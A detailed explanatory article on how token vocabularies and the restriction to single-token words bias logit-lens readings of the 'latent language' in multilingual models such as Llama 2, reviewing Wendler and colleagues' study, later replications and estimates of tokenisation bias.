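# How word choice and token splitting bias logit-lens measurements of a language model's latent language

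## How the logit lens assigns a language to a hidden state

The latent language of a multilingual language model is the language whose words get the most probability when researchers decode the model's middle layers as though they were its last. The usual decoding method, the logit lens, turns the numbers inside the network into a ranking of words and word fragments. Researchers use this measurement to study whether models that learned mostly from English text process French or Chinese prompts by way of English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this research in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They quote a news report's claim that the machine "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment, and they set out to replace such speculation with a measurement. They argue that a detour through English could carry English vocabulary, grammar and metaphor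 into a model's answers in other languages.

### Tokens and vocabularies

A token is a unit of text in the model's vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and the model can read and write only sequences of these tokens. Llama 2, Meta's family of open models that Wendler and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of V = 32,000 tokens.

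Many vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a 1990s data-compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts with single characters as its symbols. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In the paper's toy example, the training text consists of the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merge joins "r" to an end-of-word mark. The next three join "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", then "e" to the word-final "r". "Low" and the ending "er" are now single symbols, so "lower", which is absent from the training text, splits into those two pieces.

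The procedure's only setting is the number of merges, which determines the vocabulary size. Strings that are frequent in the text the developers supplied become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into pieces.

The original procedure never joins symbols across a word boundary, so it needs text that is already split into words, but Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) removed this requirement with a tool that learns its units directly from raw sentences. Meta used that tool to build Llama 2's vocabulary.

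Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is too small to include every character in the world's scripts, so the model uses byte tokens for characters that have no token of their own. UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, writes each character as one to four bytes, and the vocabulary has a token for each possible byte. Llama 2 has the same vocabulary as the first LLaMA, in which Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, found fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. In their sample sentence, the character 学 ("study") is one token, but 哲, which precedes it in the word for philosophy, takes three byte tokens, none of which means anything alone.

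### Hidden states and the lens

After the input stage the network works on vectors. For each token of the prompt the model looks up a vector of d numbers, where d is 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Each layer computes an update from the vectors at the current position and all earlier positions, and adds it to what is already there:

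h(j) = h(j−1) + update(j)

The hidden state at layer j is the vector at one position after that layer. It has the same number of entries at every layer.

At the top of the stack the model has to turn the last hidden state into a prediction of the next token, and it does so in three steps. First it normalises the hidden state, which in Llama 2 means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that every hidden state has the same length. Write ĥ for the result. Then it multiplies ĥ by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The product of row and vector, u_t·ĥ, is that token's score, and it is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the token's row. Finally the softmax function converts the V scores into probabilities that add up to one:

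P(t | h) = exp(u_t·ĥ) / Σ_s exp(u_s·ĥ)

where the sum runs over all V tokens. The logit lens consists of performing these same three steps on the hidden state of an earlier layer. It requires no additional training, and it yields a complete next-token distribution for every layer and every position in the prompt.

When two tokens compete, everything else in the vocabulary cancels out of the comparison:

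P("flower" | h) / P("花" | h) = exp((u_flower − u_花)·ĥ)

A token whose score is 2 higher than another's is about 7 times as probable, and one whose score is 5 higher is about 148 times as probable. A modest shift of the hidden state toward one token's row of the unembedding matrix can therefore produce a large difference in probability.

The formula contains no term for language, so a researcher who wants a language probability has to decide which tokens count as English and which as Chinese.

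A vector from layer 20 often makes sense when it is decoded as if it came from the last layer, though nothing guarantees this. It probably works partly because each layer adds its update to the hidden state, which leaves much of that state in a form the later layers can still use. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the lens as the model's own output formula with all the remaining updates set to zero. They trace it to a 2020 experiment on GPT-2, where the decoded distributions converged fairly steadily on the final answer.

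The logit lens did worse on other models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the last input token. They also found a bias in the lens, which on average over a large amount of text gives some tokens more probability than the model's final layer does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues did not examine whether the favoured tokens belong to any particular language. If those tokens did, the lens would favour that language whatever the prompt.

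### From "fleur" to "花"

Wendler and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt that asks Llama 2 7B to translate from French into Chinese. The prompt lists four French words, meaning virtue, seat, snow and mountain, with their Chinese translations. It then gives a fifth French word, "fleur", followed by the Chinese label and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, "flower", which is a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary.

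At the final layer, the model correctly ranks 花 first. Some layers earlier, the logit lens ranks the English word "flower" first at the same position, even though the prompt contains no English and the task does not call for any.

### The experiments on Llama 2

To see whether the example was typical, Wendler and colleagues ran the lens on hundreds of such prompts in Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. These models suited the question because their training text was 89.7% English, with only 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Even so, the two trillion training tokens included about 2.6 billion in Chinese, enough for the models to handle simple Chinese tasks.

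Wendler and colleagues needed prompts whose next token was obvious, so that the difficulty of the task could not cause a wrong or vague readout. The token also had to belong to only one language. Many tokens do not, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. Three tasks built around single words met both conditions.

- In the translation task the model sees four word pairs and completes a fifth, as with "fleur". For the main Chinese results the source words were German, French and Russian, so English appeared on neither side.
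- In the repetition task the model copies a word. The prompt shows four Chinese words, each followed by itself, and then a fifth that the model has to repeat.
- In the cloze task the model fills a gap in a sentence. One English example describes something people use to play soccer and basketball, and the answer is "ball". Two solved examples precede each question.

GPT-4 wrote the cloze sentences in English, and a translation service then translated them into the other languages, so a Chinese cloze prompt might retain some English phrasing. The translation prompts are less prone to this problem because they contain only word pairs.

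For Chinese, the researchers chose words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary in both Chinese and English, so they could use the probability of each word's token as the probability of its language. At each layer, they applied the lens to the hidden state at the end of the prompt and recorded both probabilities. The two need not add up to one, because the other 31,998 tokens also receive some probability. For German, French and Russian, where many words span several tokens, they counted any token that could begin the word. They averaged over prompts, 353 for translation into Chinese and 139 each for repetition and cloze, and plotted the two averages layer by layer.

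### English in the middle layers

On the translation and cloze tasks, the probability curves have the same shape in all three model sizes. Through the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises steeply and then begins to fall. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's, and rises sharply over roughly the last five layers.

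The spread of the whole distribution changes along with the two curves. Wendler and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, which would be about 15 bits if 32,000 tokens were equally likely. For Llama 2 70B translating into Chinese, they divide the layers as follows.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's output | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, nearly uniform | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
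| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

In the middle row, an entropy of 1 to 2 bits means that the lens output is concentrated on a handful of tokens, so English's lead there is more than a slight edge among many unlikely tokens. In the first row, the nearly uniform output at layer 20 shows only that the lens identifies no likely next word, and leaves open what the hidden state contains at that depth.

The German, French and Russian experiments gave the same order, with English first and the target language last. So did a run on Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. Llama 2 had seen very little Estonian and often failed to produce the right word in the Estonian translation task, but the order was the same there too. In the Estonian cloze task, it never produced the right word.

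Wendler and colleagues also drew the path of a hidden state as a line on a two-dimensional map, with the candidate tokens as fixed points. English tokens formed one cluster and Chinese tokens another. When the 70B model translated from German into Chinese, the paths passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. This suggests that a middle-layer hidden state is close to English words as a group, not only to the one correct word. However, the distances on the map come from the same lens probabilities as the curves, so the map is not independent evidence.

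### Concepts that lie nearer to English

Wendler and colleagues preferred the interpretation that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, and that the vector for a concept lies closer to the English word for it than to the word in any other language because the model saw so much more English in training. On this account, the lens returns "flower" because that word's row of the unembedding matrix is the nearest one, even if no step in the computation produced the English word. They also considered the natural reading that Llama 2 translates into English, works out the answer there, and translates back.

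They divide the forward pass into three stages to match the table. In the first stage, the model assembles the input, for example by joining the tokens of a split word, and the hidden state is still mostly unrelated to the next token. In the second, the model represents a concept, along with the context and the output language the prompt requires. In the third, it converts the concept into a word of that language and discards the other information.

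The account comes with a three-dimensional toy picture of a globe with all tokens on the equator, English words on the left and Chinese words on the right. Position from front to back represents the concept, in this case how sweet something is. The hidden state starts at the north pole, equally far from every token. In the middle layers, it moves toward the correct degree of sweetness, and English words score highest because their vectors have a larger component in the concept direction. The hidden state moves around the equator to the Chinese word for "sweet" only in the last layers.

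The lens alone is not enough to distinguish the two readings, because a network that computed the word "flower" and then translated it would give much the same curves. Wendler and colleagues base their preference on a separate geometric measurement, in which most of a middle-layer hidden state points in directions that barely affect the score of any token. A vector that simply encoded an English word should not look like that. They still allow that English can serve as a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

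Researchers have since applied the lens to newer models, including Aya-23-8B (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025, *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*), Apertus-8B (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*) and Gemma 3 4B (Qian and Scherrer, 2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*). English still appears in the middle layers of many of them, though less strongly in some models whose training data is more balanced across languages.

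### What the lens can count

The 2024 study found an exception to this pattern when Llama 2 had to repeat a Chinese word. The probability of the Chinese token rose alongside or before that of the English one, and the separate English phase largely disappeared. English still came first when the model repeated German, French or Russian words. Wendler and colleagues suspected that the vocabulary explained the difference. Every Chinese word in their test was a single token, while many of the German, French and Russian words were split into several, and the detour through English seemed smaller when the target language had its own tokens.

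Their Estonian data complicate that explanation. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet on the repetition task Estonian overtook English in the middle layers, as Chinese did. Perhaps whole-word tokens matter less than the authors thought. Or the scoring may partly explain the Estonian curve, since it counted the probability of any fragment that could begin a word toward that word.

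Either way, the measurement depends on the vocabulary as well as on the hidden state, because the lens can assign probability only to tokens. "Flower" and 花 each have a row in Llama 2's unembedding matrix, so their scores are directly comparable. If a word has no row of its own, the lens can score only a first piece of it. English has far more whole-word tokens than most languages do, so the English that the lens finds in the middle layers may partly reflect the vocabulary rather than the model's hidden states.

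## Restricting the test to words that are one token in each language

The most direct way to keep the vocabulary from distorting the comparison is to test only single-token words, which the vocabulary contains whole. Wendler and colleagues did this by scanning Llama 2's 32,000 tokens for Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens. They used 139 of these words, mostly nouns.

They then translated the English words into German, French and Russian with DeepL, a machine translation service. They gave DeepL each word with its cloze sentence, which helped it pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. They dropped a word if the translated sentence needed a different one, or if the same token could begin both the word and its English counterpart. In their example, the French "photographier" and the English "photograph" both begin with the token "photo", so a high probability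 for "photo" would not show which language the model favoured.

The table gives the words that remained, along with those from a later run on Estonian.

| Language | Words | Single-token words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| English | 132 | 132 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

Only the comparison between Chinese and English fully restricts the test to single-token words. The German, French and Russian lists are translations of words that met this requirement in Chinese and English, but the translations themselves did not have to be single tokens. For those languages, the researchers instead used first-token matching, which counts any token that could begin the word.

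The ban on shared prefix tokens seems to have excluded the most words in French. There were 118 prompts for translation from French into Chinese, where the French word is only the question, but 56 for the repetition task, where the French word is the answer. The corresponding figures are 120 and 104 for German, and 115 and 115 for Russian, whose Cyrillic words cannot begin with the same letters as English ones. English has borrowed heavily from French, so the French words that remain are those that look least like English.

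### The case for the rule

The argument for single-token words has three premises. A single-token word has one row in the unembedding matrix, so the lens gives it one probability. The lens predicts the next token from one hidden state, so it can measure the whole word's probability at one position, before the model has written any of its answer. If the word exists in only one language, its probability can stand for that language. If all three premises hold, a gap between the English and Chinese probabilities cannot come from one word having more tokens than the other.

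The assumption that each word has one probability is only roughly true. Llama 2's vocabulary contains "flower" but also "f", "fl" and "flow", and the model could begin the word with any of them. The formula in Wendler and colleagues' appendix counts the probabilities of all four tokens toward the English word, and also counts the probability of the first byte token of 花 toward the Chinese one.

Many vocabularies also store a word together with the space before it. Llama 3's vocabulary has a token for "llama" with a leading space but none for "llama" without one, according to *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), a study of how models share meanings across languages and types of data. The same word can therefore be one token in mid-sentence but several after a quotation mark, where the answers in the translation prompts begin.

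Reading the word at one position is sounder, because the lens predicts the next token. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) treats next-token prediction as the lens's main purpose and uses a separate method for longer answers. However, the lens does not show where a word ends. In the sample prompt, the Chinese answer for the French "siège" ("seat") is 座, but 座 is also the first character of 座位, the more usual word for a seat, so a high probability for 座 at that position fits either word. The prompt makes 座 alone more likely, because all four of its examples are single characters followed by a closing quotation mark.

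Whether a word belongs to only one language depends on which languages the test compares. Chinese and Japanese both write "flower" as 花 and "mountain" as 山. This overlap doesn't matter when the test compares Chinese only with English, but it would if Japanese were also a candidate. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese with Japanese, so they used 166 word pairs with the same meaning but different characters. However, some of their English answers were also French words, which they suspect raised the English reading in Lucie-7B, a model trained on similar amounts of English and French.

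Another assumption in the argument is that each concept has one right word in each language. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, point out that "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" are all good French words for a shop. The 2024 test on Llama 2 accepted only one translation, so it did not count any probability that the lens gave to a synonym. This could lower the reading for any language, especially when the accepted word is not the one people normally use.

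### What kind of word passes

Only frequent strings become single tokens, so the words that meet this restriction are common and short. The published examples are also mostly concrete, such as "snow", "mountain", "ball" and "rock". The cloze task may also have favored concrete words, since it is easier to write a one-sentence clue for a ball than for an abstract idea.

For Chinese, the rule favours single characters, because the vocabulary holds few longer Chinese strings. Some of these characters, such as 花 and 雪 ("snow"), are everyday words, but others are less natural as translations. The sample prompt gives 德 for "vertu" ("virtue"), where a modern writer would more often use 美德. 德 is also the first character of the Chinese name for Germany, and 座 is a counting word for mountains and buildings.

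This could tilt the result toward English. The row for 德 in the unembedding matrix covers every use of the character, whereas the row for "virtue" covers a much narrower range. A hidden state that represents virtue might lie nearer to the English row because that row is more specific. A general preference for English would produce the same lens result. Comparing characters that have one main meaning with characters that have several would test whether specificity has this effect, but the published curves average over both kinds.

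### Selection by the amount of text

Whether a word is a single token depends partly on its language. An Estonian noun may be as common in Estonian as its translation is in English, but the tokenizer still splits it if the developers built the vocabulary from text with little Estonian. That would explain the 1% share in the table above.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) provide a wider comparison in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They compiled a list of words in five languages, ranging from "dog" and "water" to "gobbledygook" and "incomprehensibility", and counted the tokens each word takes in four models. Their counts cover 75 English words and 64 in each other language. The table shows the share of words that are single tokens.

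| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Dutch | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 78% | 61% | 53% | 52% |
| Aya-23-35B | 79% | 73% | 50% | 45% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73% | 55% | 31% | 30% | 27% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 87% | 0% | 33% | 27% | 23% |

English has the highest share in every model, but the other figures vary widely. Applying the rule to this list would leave 50 Mandarin words for Gemma and none for Mixtral. If a word had to be one token in all five languages, at most 33 words would remain for Gemma and at most 17 for Llama 3.1. Two models tested under the same rule may therefore be tested on different words, which could cause a difference in their English readouts.

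The amount of text in a language affects whether its words become single tokens. It probably also affects how well the model learns those words, since developers tend to build vocabularies from text like the text they train on. Restricting the test to single-token words therefore probably selects the words the model knows best, and it leaves very few words in a language with little text. The shares are also evidence about whether the vocabulary or the training data causes the English readout, but they cannot settle that question alone.

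### What does not follow for ordinary words

The Chinese results describe at most 139 words. The 353 prompts for translation into Chinese consist of 120 German, 118 French and 115 Russian questions that draw on the same set of Chinese answers. The confidence bands around the curves show how much the readings vary among these prompts. They do not cover ineligible words, and they are probably too narrow even for eligible words, because prompts that share an answer are not independent.

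Results from single-token words may not carry over to words that the tokenizer splits. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) tested how well models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Performance was lower where the words had several tokens (coefficient −0.58, standard error 0.13), and multilingual models split words more often. This correlation concerns accuracy rather than latent language, but it is a reason not to assume that models treat split words like whole ones.

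A word list made up mostly of nouns may also make English easier to find. Schut and colleagues had each of their four models write 720 sentences, and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared when they decoded the layers. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya it seldom did for prepositions and determiners. A list of prepositions might therefore have given a much weaker result. Schut and colleagues' measure is looser than a comparison of two probabilities, so the percentages from the two methods can't be compared, but they measured nouns and prepositions the same way.

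The word lists also can't be used to rank languages by how strongly English shows up for each one. The French list lost about half of its words because they resemble English, the Russian list lost none, and the share of single-token words ranges from 1% for Estonian to 100% for Chinese.

### Later studies

Some later work keeps the rule for different reasons. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) investigates how a model processes a familiar word that has been split into several tokens. The experiment compares the split word with the same word as one token, so it needs words that have their own token. From 338,850 candidate English words, the researchers kept those that are single tokens in each model's vocabulary. The restriction is harmless here because the research question is about single-token words.

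*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* applies the rule to running text, on the grounds that exactly parallel English and Chinese tokens are hard to find. The study uses a position in a Chinese text only if the next token is a complete Chinese word whose dictionary translation is one English token. In the worked example, 今天 ("today") passes, but 是 ("to be") fails because its translation takes more than one token. 是 is among the most frequent words in Chinese, so a sample from running text is still unrepresentative if the filter stays this strict.

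Other studies relaxed the rule. Dumas and colleagues, a group that includes all four of the original study's authors, accepted words of several tokens and added up the probabilities of every token that could begin any synonym. They still required that the sets of tokens they compared not overlap. Trinley and colleagues used this word set for 13 languages and applied a probability threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. Bayazit and colleagues relaxed the rule further by keeping words that share a prefix token with English. This makes their lists less selective, but the shared token counts toward both languages.

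Researchers can also avoid shared tokens by choosing languages instead of words. *Getting More from Less* (2024), a study of how training on some languages improves others, warns that overlapping prefix tokens cause errors in the readout. It limits its logit-lens test to Chinese, Japanese and Russian, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. It therefore doesn't test French and German, where the overlap is worst.

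A third group of studies drops the one-token rule. Zhong and colleagues object that most words have several tokens, so a single-token probability does not match practical use. They instead score whole words by combining the probabilities of all their tokens. Schut and colleagues choose words of different lengths and parts of speech. Qian and Scherrer do not use translated word pairs. They add up the probability of whole scripts, of characters found in only one of two related languages, and of English function words.

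A sample that includes longer words can still be unrepresentative. The definitions experiment by Dumas and colleagues starts from 200 "picturable" words on a list of Basic English, and they acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts. Another of their experiments has 200 pairs of prompts but only 41 source concepts. These lists no longer depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary in the same way, but they still consist mostly of things that can be drawn.

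### The defence of a narrow test

Wendler and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They describe their tasks as toy-like but "essential as a first step to illustrate existence", and call for later analyses that go beyond single tokens.

Testing only words that are one token in each language gives good support for the claim that English words can score higher than Chinese ones in the middle layers of a model answering in Chinese. Even one unrepresentative class of words is enough to show that this happens. The selection also favours Chinese in one respect, since it uses characters common enough to have tokens in a vocabulary with few Chinese characters, but English still scored higher. When Zhong and colleagues ran cloze tasks in Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic with their own word list and whole-word scoring, English again scored higher in Llama 2's middle layers.

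The defence does not extend to how often English leads, or by how much. Those results depend on which words are tested, and the available evidence does not settle whether the restriction overstates or understates them. The rarity of English equivalents for prepositions suggests that a test on nouns overstates the role of English in ordinary text. But Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens assigned substantially more probability to English in open-ended text than in their test with known answers. They also replaced word matching with a language classifier for the open-ended text, so the increase may be due to the scoring rather than the words. For most languages, a stricter selection of words would not help because, as with Estonian, almost no words would be left to test.

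## Why an English-heavy vocabulary makes English readouts likelier

Whichever test words a researcher chooses, the lens divides all of its probability at every layer among the tokens in the model's vocabulary. If most of those tokens are English, English may have an advantage unrelated to what the model computes. The lens cannot read out a word in one step if the word has no token of its own. A model also tends to give a string more probability when it is one token than when it is two. And English often has several tokens for the same idea, such as plurals, capitalised forms and synonyms, which all count toward English when a researcher adds up probability by language.

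### How much of the vocabulary is English

*BigTranslate* (2023) describes the first LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary, which Llama 2 also uses, as mainly English and Latin. *Ziya2* (2023) counts over 600 Chinese tokens in it, or about 2% of the total. Meta probably built the vocabulary from text that contained almost no Chinese. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates from the tokenizer's list of merges that Chinese made up 0.0% of that text. The Chinese characters may have entered the vocabulary as starting symbols, which don't require merges.

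*SambaLingo* (2024) measured an average of 2.07 tokens per Japanese word with Llama 2's original tokenizer, and 0.93 after the developers added 25,000 Japanese tokens. The average can fall below one because some tokens cover more than one word. The developers of Swallow, another Japanese adaptation of Llama 2, added only 11,176 Japanese tokens, which made up about a quarter of the enlarged vocabulary (*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, 2024).

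Newer vocabularies are larger and contain many more Chinese tokens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, counted the Chinese tokens in several open models. The table gives their approximate figures, except for the Llama 2 count, which comes from *Ziya2*.

| Vocabulary | All tokens | Chinese tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | over 600 | 2% |
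| Gemma 1 and 2 | 256,000 | 21,000 | 8% |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | 30,000 | 12% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 151,000 | 25,000 | 17% |
| GLM4 | 150,000 | 28,000 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 130,000 | 35,000 | 27% |

English tokens are harder to count, because many languages use the Latin alphabet and share its tokens. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, sorts the tokens in several models' vocabularies by script. Latin-script tokens make up 76% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 68% of Aya-23-8B's, so the English shares must be lower. Chinese and Japanese tokens together make up 4% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 9% of Aya-23-8B's.

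Combining Chinese and Japanese is safer here, because the benchmark's "Japanese" category seems to include characters that Chinese also uses. The benchmark lists 25,758 Japanese tokens and 5,030 Chinese tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary, which together come close to the 30,000 tokens that Zhang and colleagues count as Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese reasoning models, reports only English against non-English tokens in its logit-lens analysis because of the same overlap.

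Developers can choose a different balance of languages. The first models from LLM-jp, a Japanese research collaboration, had a vocabulary that combined 30,000 Japanese tokens, 20,000 English tokens and 10,000 code tokens, or about 50,000 after duplicates were removed, according to *LLM-jp* (2024). But the group's latest vocabulary, though also intended for Japanese, has 196,608 tokens and comes from text that was 68% English and code, 18% Japanese and 9% Chinese, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026).

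Token counts also don't measure how well the model has learned each token. Zhang and colleagues examined the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary that have more than two Chinese characters, and classed 773 of them, or 47%, as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography websites. GPT-4o correctly explained 44% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88% of normal Chinese ones. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary. The polluted tokens add to the Chinese total but are of little use for expressing a concept in Chinese.

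### Words that have no token

When a word has no token of its own, the logit lens can return only a piece of it, even if the model represents the word as a unit.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested this for words that a model reads as several tokens. The researchers took the hidden state at each word's last token, layer by layer, and checked whether the model could reproduce the whole word from it. The model succeeded in at least one layer for 77.4% of the words, and layer 7 gave the best results. For most of these words, then, the model seems to have an internal equivalent of a token that the logit lens cannot display.

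Those words were in the input, whereas latent-language tests look for the word the model is about to write. The result still matters for how researchers interpret a missing word. Suppose a middle layer represents "flower" in a form equally close to English and Estonian. If only the English word is a single token, the lens can show it whole but not the Estonian word, so the readout looks English. Researchers can look for pieces of the Estonian word instead, but that introduces other errors.

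### Several tokens for one idea

An English noun usually has more written forms than a Chinese one. A vocabulary can hold "flower", "flowers" and "Flower", each with and without a leading space, as well as "blossom" and "bloom". Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, and a noun like 花 stays the same in the plural.

The softmax formula shows how much these extra tokens can matter. If n tokens all have the score s, together they get as much probability as one token with the score s + ln n:

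n · exp(s) = exp(s + ln n)

Five English tokens with the same score together get as much probability as one token whose score is 1.6 higher. If a hidden state were equally close to five English tokens and one Chinese token, and far from all others, English would get five sixths of the probability.

Whether this affects a result depends on which tokens the researchers add up. Trinley and colleagues summed over synonyms in each language, and Qian and Scherrer summed over whole scripts, so additional tokens raise the totals in both studies. Wendler and colleagues compared one English word with its Chinese counterpart. In the example above, the additional English tokens would lower both words' probabilities equally, to one sixth each, so neither language would lead. But their formula also includes a few prefix tokens, and English words tend to have more of these, so the vocabulary can still affect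 the comparison somewhat.

The number of English tokens also can't by itself explain why English rises and then falls across layers, because the vocabulary is the same at every layer. Qian and Scherrer found that, in a model whose target language was Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The list of function words was fixed, so the change must come from the hidden state. A large number of English tokens could make such a peak higher, but only once the hidden state has moved toward them.

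### How to measure tokenisation bias

The best measured of these effects is the advantage a string has when it is a single token rather than split into several. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) defines tokenisation bias as the effect of a property of the tokenizer on a model's ability to predict a string of characters. The property it studies is whether the vocabulary contains the string as a token.

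Take a string v, and average the log-probability that a model gives to its characters over the contexts in which they occur. Let Y₁(v) be this average for a model trained with a token for v, and Y₀(v) the average if the same model had been trained without it. The tokenisation bias is the difference:

ψ(v) = Y₁(v) − Y₀(v)

If the vocabulary has a single token for "hello", the word's probability is the probability of that token. Otherwise, it is the product of the probabilities of the word's pieces, such as P("he") × P("llo" after "he"). Log probabilities are given in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so a difference of 1 nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

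Each model is trained with one vocabulary, so only one of the two averages exists for any string. Comparing strings that have tokens with strings that don't would be misleading, because the vocabulary contains the more frequent strings, which models predict better anyway. Feeding "he" and "llo" to a model that has a token for "hello" would not help either, because the model never saw that split during training.

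Lesci and colleagues solve this with a regression-discontinuity design, a method common in the social sciences. The classic example is a scholarship with a pass mark. Students just above and just below the mark are similar, so if their later results jump at the mark, the scholarship is the likely cause. Byte-pair encoding provides a similar ranking because it adds tokens one at a time until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the string ranked 31,990 gets a token and the string ranked 32,010 does not, although the two are about equally common.

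The researchers first built a vocabulary of 320,000 tokens, so that they knew which strings would come next after any cutoff. They then shortened it to about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens and trained small models with the same design as Llama on each version. They could not use existing models, because developers seldom publish the tokens that just missed the cutoff. Finally, they fitted a straight line with a jump in it to the strings in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff:

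Y(v) = α + β · rank(v)/1000 + ψ · W(v) + error

Here W(v) is 1 if the string has a token and 0 if it does not. The term with β accounts for the gradual change in probability as strings become rarer, and ψ is the jump at the cutoff. The fit leaves out strings that are part of a longer token, such as "he" when "hello" is also in the vocabulary, because the longer token changes how often the shorter one occurs.

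The method assumes that without the cutoff, the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank. This is plausible because the developers fix the vocabulary size without looking at how well the model predicts particular strings. The estimate was unstable when the window held fewer than 500 strings but settled once it held at least 1,000 on each side of the cutoff. More flexible curves gave similar results with more noise.

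### How large the bias is

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings that had their own token had an average log-probability of −7.72. The estimate for the same strings without their own token was −10.60. The difference is 2.88 nats, so having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. With WordPiece, another way of building a vocabulary, the effect was 2.51 nats, or a factor of about 12.

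The bias was smaller in larger models, at about 1 nat (a factor of 2.7) with 850 million parameters. But it was nearly the same with 340 million, so there is no sign that it would disappear in much larger models. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, cites the factor of 17 as causal evidence, but that figure comes from a very small model. The models in latent-language studies have billions of parameters, so 2.7 is a better starting point for them.

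The bias was large at the start of training, fell sharply within the first 2,000 steps, and then grew slowly until training ended at step 50,000. Lesci and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since one would expect a model to depend less on its tokenizer as it improves. Even in the largest models, the bias did not seem to decline over the course of training.

The bias was also weaker with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens than with one of 32,000, but about the same with 32,000 and 128,000. Lesci and colleagues suggest that strings near the cutoff of a small vocabulary are more frequent, so the model is trained on them more often even when they are split. If so, the bias could be stronger for words that are rare in the training text, as most Estonian words were for Llama 2. However, the similar results at 32,000 and 128,000 suggest that it does not grow indefinitely.

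Lesci and colleagues point out that the bias may make models less likely to produce text in languages whose words tokenizers split into more tokens. They did not test this, because they trained their models only on English.

### A perfect model and a uniform one

Two theorems in the same study describe the extremes. According to the first, the bias is zero in a perfect model, one that gives every text its true probability. Suppose "flower" has a true probability of 0.2 in some context. A perfect model with a token for "flower" gives that token 0.2. A perfect model that splits the word might give "fl" 0.25, because other words also begin with it, and then give "ower" 0.8, so the whole word still gets 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

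The proof works the same way for any string. A tokenizer turns each text into exactly one sequence of tokens. A perfect model assigns that sequence the text's true probability and assigns zero to any other sequence that spells the same text, so the characters get their true probability whatever the model's vocabulary. The bias therefore exists because real models are imperfect, and multiplying several probabilities does not by itself put a split word at a disadvantage.

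The second theorem is about a model that gives every token the same probability, 1/V, as an untrained model approximately does. A word of k tokens then has a probability of 1/V to the power k. The gap between a one-token word and a word of k tokens is (k − 1) · ln V, which is at least ln V for any split word. For V = 32,000, the numbers are:

| Word | Probability | Gap to a one-token word |
|---|---|---|
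| One token | 1/32,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| Two tokens | (1/32,000)² ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.4 nats |
| Three tokens | (1/32,000)³ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 20.7 nats |

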